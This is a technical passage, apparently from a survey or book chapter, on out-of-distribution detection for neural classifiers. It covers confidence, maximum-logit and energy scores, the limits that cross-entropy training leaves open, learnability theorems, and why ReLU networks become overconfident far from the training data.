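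The advantage was larger for classifiers that can give a photograph several labels at once. A picture of a person walking a dog should produce high logits for both "person" and "dog", but with the softmax, a higher logit for one label lowers the probability of the other. On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that can have several labels, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.2% for the MSP and 90.9% for the maximum logit.

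The maximum logit has much less to correct on CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports average AUROCs on this dataset of 90.08% for the MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit.

The lower logits may still contain useful information. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combined the maximum logit with several of the next largest, choosing how many to include for each network. This reduced FPR95 on an ImageNet benchmark by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone.

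### The energy score

The energy score uses all the logits:

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The name "energy" comes from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines the energy as the negative of this expression, so familiar inputs should have low energy and a high energy score.

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax, which links the score to the MSP. The numerator of the MSP is the exponential of the largest logit. Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives:

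log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

For picture A, the energy score is 6.01 and the log of the MSP is 6 − 6.01, or about −0.01. The corresponding values for picture B are 12.05 and −0.05. The energy score therefore ranks B above A, as the maximum logit does.

The energy score is at least as large as the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for a thousand, and the difference reaches it only when all the logits are equal. When one logit is much larger than the others, the two scores are almost the same.

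Liu and colleagues used the identity to criticise the MSP. Both the maximum logit and the energy score tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes information that could separate ID from OOD inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number have nearly equal MSPs, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

In the original experiments, the energy score's main advantage was a lower FPR95. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over six outlier sets fell from 51.0% with the MSP to 33.0% with the energy score, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On two of the six sets, textures and house numbers, the energy score had a lower AUROC than the MSP but still improved FPR95. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

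### Activation shaping

Another family of methods alters the features before computing the logits and, usually, the energy score. ReAct caps each feature at a fixed maximum, because OOD inputs sometimes produce a few abnormally large activations that inflate the logits. ASH sets most of the smaller activations to zero and can enlarge the rest, while SCALE keeps all of them and multiplies them by a factor calculated from the input's own activations. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found an average FPR95 of 57.5% for the plain energy score, 30.8% for ReAct, 22.8% for ASH and 21.9% for SCALE. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) rescales the logits instead and leaves the network intact.

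### What the loss leaves open

The maximum logit and the energy score depend on something that the training loss ignores. Take any function c(x) and add its value to all the logits for input x. The differences between the logits stay the same, and so does the softmax:

exp(zₖ + c(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c(x)) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The common factor exp(c(x)) cancels, so the cross-entropy doesn't change either. But the maximum logit and the energy score both change by c(x), which can differ for every input.

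The last column of the table shows the effect of adding 7 to the logits of picture A.

| Score | A (6, 1, 1) | B (12, 9, 1) | A with 7 added (13, 8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.987 | 0.953 | 0.987 |
| Negative entropy | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| MSP at T = 1,000 | 0.3344 | 0.3349 | 0.3344 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Energy score | 6.01 | 12.05 | 13.01 |

The maximum logit and the energy score now rank A first. Two classifiers can therefore give identical probabilities for every input while these scores flag completely different inputs as OOD. Setting c(x) to minus the original energy score turns the logits into log-probabilities. The energy score is then zero for every input, so its AUROC is 50%, although the classifier's accuracy is unchanged.

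This problem also affects familiar inputs. With unlimited data and perfect training, cross-entropy would determine the class probabilities, and therefore the MSP, throughout the training distribution's support, but it still wouldn't determine the energy score of any training image.

Temperature scaling avoids the problem because it can be computed from the probabilities alone, as Mattei and Loureiro show. At high T, however, it has a milder version of the same weakness because the score depends on the mean logit. Reducing a wrong class's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred million barely affects the loss but lowers that class's logit by 4.6 relative to the others.

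Liu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the energy score as a measure of how probable the input is. They define a density from the logits:

p(x) = exp(S(x)) / Z

Z is the integral of exp(S(x)) over all possible inputs. It is hard to compute, but it is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by S(x) gives the same order as ranking them by this p(x). The paper concludes from this that the energy score is aligned with the density of the data and that the MSP isn't.

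The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that this p(x) resembles the distribution that produced the training data. For any density q(x), adding log q(x) − S(x) to every logit makes the energy score equal to log q(x) and leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, so an ordinary classifier is compatible with any density.

The formula came from earlier work that did train the density. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduced JEM, a joint energy-based model, which uses the classifier's logits to model the inputs as well as the labels. It notes that shifting the logits leaves an ordinary classifier unaffected but changes JEM's density, and describes this as an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) states more generally that the shift can be any function of the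 input. JEM's training favors some shifts over others, whereas training with cross-entropy alone does not.

The energy score's success doesn't seem to come from tracking the data's density. If it did, JEM's density should also make a good detector. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) reports that JEM's density had an AUROC of only 67% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers, compared with 91% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the results differed, since the two scores have the same form up to a constant. The networks were trained differently, so this isn't a controlled test.

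The way the optimiser works may be part of the explanation. For a single example, the derivative of the cross-entropy is pₖ − 1 for the correct class's logit and pₖ for each of the others, and these add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the output layer's weights therefore cancel across classes, and the sum of the weights over the classes keeps its initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this sum towards zero. The mean logit depends on this sum, so it should end up near zero for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

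In such a network, the maximum logit nearly equals its lead over the mean logit, which the MSP measures at a high temperature. The energy score is also close to the maximum logit whenever one class dominates. All three scores would then mostly reflect how strongly the features favour one class over the average class, with no need for a density. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, such as Adam, don't preserve the sum exactly, so the level of the logits can depend on the training method.

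This would also explain a result that seems at odds with ODIN's. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 1,000 in the energy score and found that higher ones made detection worse. For large T, the score T log Σ exp(zₖ/T) is approximately T log K plus the mean logit. If the mean logit is nearly the same for every input, the score can barely distinguish them.

Some later methods try to control the level of the logits directly. This matters most for graphs, such as networks of linked documents, where detectors often combine each node's score with its neighbours' scores. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) points out that one extreme score can then distort the scores around it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes NODE-SAFE, a remedy that limits how much the size and the sum of the logits vary between nodes during training.

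*TriScore* (2026) makes a simpler correction for image classifiers. It subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy score, so that a class with consistently high logits doesn't make every input look familiar. But the correction is the same for all inputs, so it can't remove a shift that varies between inputs.

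## The argument that the conditional is undefined away from the training data

Cross-entropy training determines the MSP only on the support of the training distribution. The main objection to confidence-based detection starts from this restriction:

1. The training loss is an average over the training distribution.
2. That distribution determines p(y|x) only up to sets of inputs with probability zero, so p(y|x) has no value where p(x) = 0.
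3. Two classifiers that agree on the support have the same expected loss, whatever they output elsewhere.
4. A classifier's output elsewhere therefore comes from its architecture, initialisation and optimiser.
5. The MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score and their relatives are all functions of that output.

The conclusion is that the training objective doesn't guarantee a low score for an OOD input. Some of these premises are less certain than others, and the conclusion doesn't depend on all of them.

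### Two classifiers with the same loss

Suppose every training input is the number 0 or the number 1, and the correct class is the number itself. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the lead d(x), which is the logit for class 1 minus the logit for class 0. Consider two classifiers, F and G:

F: d(x) = 20x − 10

G: d(x) = 20x − 10 + 40x(1 − x)

The extra term in G is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so F and G give the same outputs on all the training data.

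| Input | Lead in F | MSP of F | Lead in G | MSP of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.99995 | −10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Both classifiers have a cross-entropy of 0.000045. At the input 0.5, F is split evenly between the classes, while G is as confident as it is on the training inputs. With a threshold of 0.99, a detector based on F flags the input and one based on G accepts it. Changing the 40 to −40 gives a third classifier with the same loss, which assigns the input to class 0 with the same confidence as G.

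The same construction works for images. Adding a function that is zero on the support to any classifier's logits leaves its expected loss unchanged. If a set of outliers lies entirely outside the support, one such function makes the output uniform on every outlier, which puts the AUROC of the MSP near 100%. Another pushes the MSP of every outlier towards 1, which puts the AUROC near zero.

Researchers have trained real networks to differ in this way. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces D-BAT, which trains a second model to fit the same data as the first but disagree with it on a set of OOD inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models that perform similarly on ID data but behave differently on OOD data. The number of such models indicates how far the training data are from determining a unique solution.

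### An average over the training distribution

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, rewrite the expected cross-entropy in a way that separates what a classifier can change from what it can't. If q(y|x) is the classifier's output, then:

expected loss = average over p(x) of [entropy of p(y|x) + divergence of q(y|x) from p(y|x)]

The entropy is the same for every classifier. The divergence is zero when the output equals the true conditional and positive otherwise. For the blurry photographs described earlier, a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 50% instead of the correct 70% has a divergence of 0.082. This error adds 0.0082 to the loss if one training input in ten is a blurry photograph, less than a ten-millionth if one in a million is, and nothing if none are.

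Practical training departs from this formula. Weight decay restricts the network's function everywhere, but it carries no information about which inputs are outliers. Data augmentation extends the support of the training distribution by adding altered copies of the images. Outlier exposure adds a loss term for examples of outliers.

A more serious complication is that the equal-loss construction also applies to new photographs of cats, because the training set is finite and almost no photograph the classifier is given later will be in it. If the construction rules out any guarantee for aeroplanes, it seems to rule out any guarantee for cats too, yet image classifiers label new photographs of cats very well.

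The No Free Lunch theorem is the general form of this worry, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version that needs only counting. With n possible inputs, k classes and m observed labels, kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data. With ten inputs, two classes and seven known labels, eight labellings remain. For any given unseen input, four of them put it in one class and four put it in the other. Someone who considered all labellings equally likely at the start would therefore have learned nothing about the unseen inputs.

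*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that real tasks aren't like this. Assumptions such as smoothness link each input to others, so the training photographs carry information about new ones from the same distribution. But those assumptions don't determine what happens outside that distribution. Two candidate functions can be equally smooth and simple, nearly coincide in the training range, and diverge beyond it. Enough data from that range will eventually show which is right if they differ slightly within it, but no amount will distinguish F from G, because they are identical there.

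Anyone who doubts a classifier's outputs for new cats can test it on held-out photographs, where one that merely fits its training set will do badly, but held-out ID data can't distinguish F from G.

### When a right answer exists

The conditional p(y|x) is undefined off the support because it equals p(x, y) divided by p(x), and both are zero there. The conclusion doesn't depend on this premise, because F and G would have the same loss even if 0.5 had a correct label. The premise does matter for deciding what the classifier ought to output.

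Under semantic shift, no label is correct. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a weather-service chatbot that sorts requests into known types. Most sentences unrelated to the weather don't fit any of them. Likewise, a picture of an aeroplane has no true probability of being a cat rather than a dog, so a cat-dog classifier that gives "cat" a 95% probability isn't misestimating one. An even split would be more useful to a detector, but it wouldn't be more accurate. A larger network or more pictures of cats and dogs can't make the output more accurate either, because there is no correct value for it to converge to.

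Under covariate shift, inputs have correct labels even though the training data don't cover them. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that distinguishes sitting birds from flying ones. All its training pictures of sitting birds show them in trees, but its users also want it to recognise birds sitting on snow or water. Kaur and colleagues call this larger set of inputs the intended distribution. The conditional has a value across this distribution, even where the training density is zero, and a confident answer may be correct. A low score for a bird on snow would often be a false alarm.

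Familiar backgrounds can cause the opposite error. Kaur and colleagues cite results in which classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds were tested on pictures of water or land with no bird. The MSP detected 25% of these pictures and the energy score 26%. If waterbirds usually appear against water in the training data, a classifier can reduce its loss by recognising either the bird or the water, and the loss does little to favour one over the other.

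Where the training density is low but positive, p(y|x) is defined, but errors add little to the training loss. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note that guarantees exist as long as the ratio of the test density to the training density is bounded. Suppose night-time photographs make up 1% of the training distribution and 50% of the inputs in use. If no kind of input has become more than 50 times as common, the average loss in use is at most 50 times the average loss on the training distribution. As the share of night-time photographs in training falls towards zero, this factor grows without limit and the guarantee becomes useless.

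Networks can predict poorly even where the training density is low but not zero. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer to predict a missing value from a few examples, using only examples from functions with a single step. Its predictions were close to optimal for examples that were likely under this training distribution. As the examples became less likely, its predictions increasingly resembled the value of the nearest example.

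### Networks trained on 0 and 1

Müller and colleagues also tested the F and G example experimentally. They trained 100 small networks to classify the inputs 0 and 1, changing only the random seed. All of them did well on those two inputs, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely across seeds.

Müller and colleagues then repeated the training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the inputs, and the networks became much more consistent across the whole interval. They conclude that extrapolation is typically unreliable and recommend avoiding it, for example by augmenting the training data.

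Gaussian noise has a positive density everywhere, so p(y|x) now has a value for every number. The log odds of class 1 are 100(x − 0.5), so the two classes are equally likely at 0.5, and class 0 has a probability of 99.995% at 0.4. Only about three in a million training inputs lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so much of the networks' consistency there probably comes from the more numerous inputs on either side and from the networks' tendency to vary smoothly.

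The formula gives the conditional a value everywhere, but it doesn't make confidence low on inputs that are very improbable under both classes. At x = 2, which is ten standard deviations from the nearest class centre, the log-odds are 150 because the input is far more probable under class 1 than under class 0. A classifier that recovered p(y|x) perfectly would therefore have an MSP of almost exactly 1 there.

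### What the architecture and the data contribute

The fourth premise is too strong if it means that the training data don't affect the output elsewhere. The same weights compute the output for cats and for aeroplanes, and those weights depend on the data. The loss doesn't determine whether training produces F or G, but the data, architecture and optimiser together do, possibly in a regular way.

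Some architectures rule out the choice. If d(x) has to be a straight line, its values at 0 and 1 fix its value at 0.5, and G is impossible. But the one answer an architecture allows can still be bad. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) warns that separately trained linear models will generally agree even on inputs very far from the training data. Gaussian processes fall back on a prior assumption where they lack data, so they also agree there if their priors are similar. Agreement among models is therefore not evidence that the data support their answer.

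Deep networks fall somewhere between these extremes. A theorem describes the confidence of ReLU networks far enough from the training data, and experiments have found regular patterns at more ordinary distances.

### Scores from the same network

The fifth premise holds for every score covered so far. ODIN also uses gradients, and activation-shaping methods alter the features, but both use quantities that the same network computes for the same input. Replacing the MSP with the energy score can't add a constraint that was missing from training.

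A similar argument applies to a separate density model. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) considers normalizing flows, a type of density model. If a flow puts some probability away from the training images, moving that probability from one such region to another does not change the likelihood of the training data. Which outliers get high probability therefore depends on the model's built-in tendencies.

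Density models have one advantage here, because their total probability is limited to one. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would have no probability left to assign elsewhere, whereas a classifier can be 99% confident on every possible input. In practice the advantage may be small, because density is probability per unit of volume, and even a tiny amount of leftover probability produces a high density if concentrated in a small enough region.

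### What "support" means for images

The support has an obvious boundary when the inputs are 0 and 1, but not when they are photographs. One definition uses the convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of training images. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that all the test images of standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 fall outside this hull, both in pixel space and in the space of the 64 features in a trained network's last hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, the distance from the hull ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter.

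They also moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the hull. A network's accuracy fell from above 90% on the original images to 33% on the moved ones. If leaving the convex hull counts as extrapolation, image classifiers routinely extrapolate and do it well.

The support differs from the hull because it is defined by the distribution rather than the sample. New photographs from the same source therefore lie within the support even if they are outside the hull. A half-and-half blend of a cat and a lorry is inside the hull but resembles nothing the source would produce. However, nobody can locate the boundary of the support from a finite set of images. A little sensor noise might even give every possible image a positive density, so that nothing would be strictly outside the support. Müller and colleagues leave a practical definition of support as an open problem, since a network's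 training data will usually omit inputs of very low density as well as impossible ones.

Built-in invariances extend the region that the loss controls. Suppose a network always gives a shifted image the same output as the original. If two such networks agree on a photograph of a cat in the centre of the frame, they must also agree when the cat is in the corner, even if no training picture looks like that. Netanyahu and colleagues similarly mention that networks with built-in rotational symmetry make accurate predictions for three-dimensional objects in new orientations.

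Invariance helps with covariate shift but can be harmful when the input belongs to a new class. If a network maps an aeroplane to the same features as a training photograph of a cat, training on the photograph also constrains the output for the aeroplane, so the network confidently classifies the aeroplane as a cat.

### Whether any algorithm could do better

The argument so far concerns classifiers trained with cross-entropy. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm that receives only ID data can learn to detect outliers.

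The learnability of OOD detection is defined over a set of possible situations, each with its own ID distribution and OOD distribution. The algorithm receives labelled ID samples and picks a detector from a fixed family, such as all networks with a given architecture. The detector's risk is its average error on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. Detection is learnable if the expected risk approaches the lowest risk available in the family as the number of samples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

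If the set includes every possible situation, detection isn't learnable for any family that contains at least two different detectors. The difficulty comes from overlap between the ID and OOD distributions. In the extreme case, the two are identical, and the best detector accepts everything if 10% of inputs are outliers but rejects everything if 90% are. The ID samples look the same either way, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between these detectors. Fang and colleagues prove that partial overlap also prevents learning, provided that the family can reduce the error to zero on ID inputs and on OOD inputs separately. They suspect that some near-OOD tasks have this kind of overlap.

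Disjoint supports don't guarantee that OOD detection is learnable either. A theorem shows that learning is still impossible if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input as OOD, and has no limit on how many inputs its detectors can accept as ID. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into ID and OOD in every possible way. Common neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which normally makes ordinary classification learnable.

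The positive results cover detectors that threshold the MSP, the temperature-scaled MSP or the energy score. For these detectors, some architecture makes detection learnable with disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. In a finite space, a detector can succeed by accepting exactly the inputs in its training set once that set includes nearly every in-distribution input it will encounter, but no image dataset will ever be that large.

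Fang and colleagues describe this theorem as theoretical support for the MSP, ODIN and the energy score. The support is rather limited, because learnability means that some algorithm can find suitable weights for such a detector, and the theorem doesn't show that cross-entropy training finds them.

If only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if a single detector can be nearly optimal for the ID inputs and for every OOD distribution that might accompany them. Whether such a detector exists depends on which outliers are possible, and the ID data don't show that.

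A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for the AUROC. Without restrictions, the outliers might be the inputs the detector ranks highest.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. The counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If the outliers all take the excluded value, in-distribution (ID) samples don't reveal what it is. The paper also shows that when ID data and outliers have disjoint supports and a share α of the data are outliers, no algorithm can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) in every situation. With 10% outliers this limit is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 risk of accepting everything.

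Adding assumptions and relaxing the definition of learnability gives more positive results. Garov and Chaudhuri call detection uniformly learnable if one can state in advance how many samples are enough, and non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always succeeds eventually but the number of samples it needs has no general limit.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
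| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports separated by more than a known distance | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and an ID or OOD density that can't change abruptly | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex ID support with a density | Yes | No |

When a known distance separates the supports of the inlier and outlier distributions, the algorithm accepts an input if some training example lies within that distance, and it never accepts an outlier. This rule ignores the class labels, so it doesn't directly justify using confidence scores. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that a worst-case analysis can't assume.

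### A missing guarantee

The support argument shows that low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee good detection, which is a much weaker result than showing that detection fails. The equal-loss construction produces perfect detectors as easily as useless ones, and it doesn't show which kind ordinary training tends to produce.

Networks sometimes predict well outside the support of their training data and sometimes fail. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, tested a standard network on two regression tasks in which the test inputs lay entirely outside the training range. On a cosine wave with a slight upward trend, its mean squared error rose from 0.0002 inside the range to 2.37 outside. On readings from air-quality sensors, the error was 0.32 inside and 0.23 outside. The training loss did not guarantee accuracy outside the range in either task,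 but the network failed badly only on the cosine wave.

A similar contrast appears in detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier was good at distinguishing digits from other handwritten characters. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested another MNIST classifier on 31,460 handwritten characters, after removing some that looked like digits. The classifier gave 343 of them, only about 1%, a confidence of 1 to the limit of the computer's precision. No threshold could reject those characters without also rejecting every digit.

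The argument limits what counts as evidence that a detector works. Accuracy and calibration on ID data can't establish this, since F and G would do equally well on every such test. Tests on outliers are more informative, but *Predicting is not Understanding* cautions that a model may do well on OOD data by accident and still fail unexpectedly. A high AUROC on scenes and textures is direct evidence that the detector catches those outliers, but expecting it to catch X-rays requires a further assumption about how the network extrapolates.

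## What ReLU networks do far from the training data

Suppose a model with one input and two classes has a logit difference of 2x, and all its training inputs lie between −1 and 1. Its confidence is 0.88 at x = 1, on the edge of the training data, and 0.99995 at x = 5, where there is no training data. The confidence is higher at x = 5 because the logit difference is linear, so it keeps rising beyond the training data.

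Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU network, a very common type of neural network, almost always approaches 1 as an input is scaled up. This result is stronger than the support argument, which shows only that the loss doesn't determine the network's output far from the training data.

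### Linear regions

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies this function. The unit is therefore either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to the sum. As long as no unit switches on or off, every logit is an affine function of the network's input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

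The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of linear regions. Each region has flat sides and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The network applies one affine function in each region, and the functions of neighboring regions agree at their shared boundary. Many image classifiers have this structure, because convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve it.

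For example, a small ReLU network could have this logit difference:

d(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 1)

The difference between the two logits equals 2x between 0 and 1, and 3 − x above 1. The confidence is 0.88 at x = 1 and falls to 0.5 at x = 3. Beyond that point the network predicts the other class, and its confidence rises to 0.88 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 13. It keeps rising toward 1 because the logit difference has no more bends after x = 1. An outlier at x = 3 would still get the lowest possible MSP, because the confidence can fall before it rises.

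### The theorem and its proof

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues first show that the ray eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray can't leave it and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stop changing regions.

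In that region, the logit of class k is:

fₖ(αx) = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

Here vₖ is the row of weights that the region's affine function uses for class k, aₖ is a constant, and ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the input values. This sum is the slope of the logit along the ray. If class k has the largest slope, its lead over any other class j is:

α⟨vₖ − vⱼ, x⟩ + aₖ − aⱼ

The first term grows without limit and eventually outweighs the constants. The MSP is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), summing over the other classes, so it tends to 1.

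The proof requires a single class to have the largest slope, so Hein and colleagues assume that no region has two identical rows. Two classes with the same row would keep a constant gap between their logits, and if they shared the largest slope, the confidence would level off below 1. Different rows can also produce equal slopes, but only in a set of directions with zero volume, so the theorem holds for "almost any" input rather than every input.

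Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant, and they know of no way to train one to violate it.

The output of very small networks sometimes levels off in one direction. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 one-input networks to reproduce x². In 14 of them, the output grew without limit in both directions. In the other, every input weight was positive, so the hidden units' outputs approached zero for large negative inputs and the network's output approached a constant. These networks used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, so unlimited growth isn't unique to the ReLU.

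### Temperature and the other scores

Temperature scaling divides every lead by T, but a lead that grows without limit still grows without limit after the division. In the opening model, T = 1,000 only moves the point where confidence reaches 0.99995 from x = 5 to x = 5,000. A temperature that increased with distance could prevent this, but choosing it would require a way to tell which inputs are far away, which is the original problem. Hein and colleagues point out that ODIN's perturbation can't help either, because it moves the input towards higher confidence.

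The theorem concerns differences between logits, so it doesn't directly cover the maximum logit or the energy score. Far enough along the ray, both scores change linearly with α, rising if the largest logit slope is positive and falling if it is negative. If the mean logit stays near zero, as plain gradient descent with weight decay should ensure, the slopes average about zero and the largest is positive. Both scores then grow without limit, so they eventually rate the input as more in-distribution than any training image.

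### Networks built from distances

A radial-basis-function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. It computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training examples xᵢ:

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ cₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Each term is a bump centred on one training example, cₖᵢ is the height of the bump for class k, and γ controls how narrow it is. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are close to zero and the softmax gives each class about the same probability.

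Hein and colleagues also calculate how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies:

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

A is the largest total difference between the heights for any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

The RBF network in this result trains with cross-entropy, just like the ReLU network. The opposite behaviour far away comes entirely from the architecture.

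### Scaling up noise

To see how far away an input has to be in practice, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. They then clipped the scaled pixels to the valid range of 0 to 1 and measured the confidence again. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials and the share of clipped images on which the confidence was still above 95%.

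| Training data | Median factor | Above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Every network eventually reached 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts. Training the networks to be uncertain on noise raised the median factor to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but didn't remove the effect.

### Whether the limit matters for images

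Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be moved along a ray indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. Apart from the MNIST classifier, the networks in the table needed scaling factors that take most of the noise well outside the valid range.

The clipped images are valid, but the theorem doesn't explain the high confidence on them, because clipping moves them off the original ray. If a colour value is uniform between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 8.1 and clipping it gives exactly 1 about 88% of the time, so the result is a nearly white picture with coloured specks. The high confidence on such pictures is an experimental finding about these particular classifiers.

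Hein and colleagues also searched for confident predictions near smoothed noise images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence as much as possible. On the unaltered noise, the average confidence was 46% for the MNIST network and 83% for the CIFAR-10 network. After the search it was 100% for all four networks, and the AUROC was at most 3.5%. An input therefore doesn't have to be extremely far from the training data to get a confident label, although for MNIST one has to search for such inputs.

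The objection is weaker for data without a natural maximum, such as sums of money or elapsed time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to inputs in which only some of the values grow, such as the time since a patient's first visit. The proof is nearly the same, because a ray from any starting point in any direction also ends in one region. The extended theorem requires the leading class's logit to increase faster with time than the others. In the paper's experiments, predictions reached their limiting distribution within a few years after the observed visits.

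The theorem predicts very little about confidence on an ordinary outlier, such as an aeroplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. It describes the limit far along the ray, whereas the aeroplane is somewhere near the start, where confidence may be rising or falling. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments on high-dimensional data in which outputs moved towards a constant instead of diverging.

### Adding density models

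Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, guarantee low confidence far away by combining the classifier with two density models, one for ID inputs and one for outliers:

p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) p(x|in) + (λ/K) p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ p(x|out)]

Here p(y|x, in) is the ordinary softmax output, and λ is how common outliers are relative to ID inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The formula is a weighted average of the softmax output and an even split over the K classes. The weight on the even split grows with the density ratio, which is how probable the input is under the outlier model relative to the ID model. With ten classes and a softmax confidence of 99%, the combined confidence is 98.9% at a density ratio of 0.001, 54.5% at a ratio of 1 and 10.1% at a ratio of 1,000. The predicted class never changes, because the even split adds the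 same amount to every class.

Each density model is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and the guarantee depends on the outlier Gaussians being wider than the ID ones. For example, if a one-dimensional outlier Gaussian with standard deviation 2 and an ID Gaussian with standard deviation 1 have the same centre, the ratio of outlier to ID density at distance d from it is 0.5 exp(3d²/8). This is 0.5 at the centre and about 5,900 at d = 5. Because the ratio keeps growing, the confidence tends to 1/K however confident the classifier itself becomes. If the ID Gaussian were wider, the ratio would tend to zero and the confidence would approach the classifier's own. Meinke and Hein therefore keep the outlier Gaussians at least twice as wide as the ID ones throughout training.

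The guarantee only requires the tails of the two Gaussian mixtures to behave in a known way, so it holds even though a mixture of Gaussians is a crude model of photographs. This is why Meinke and Hein preferred Gaussian mixtures to more powerful density models.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the confidence for all inputs within a certain distance of a given input. For 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein computed the largest ball around each in which the confidence provably stays below 1.1/K. They then searched the same balls for inputs that would fool other detectors. For both an ordinary classifier's MSP and ODIN, they found an input in every ball that scored higher than the median ID image, with all five training sets.

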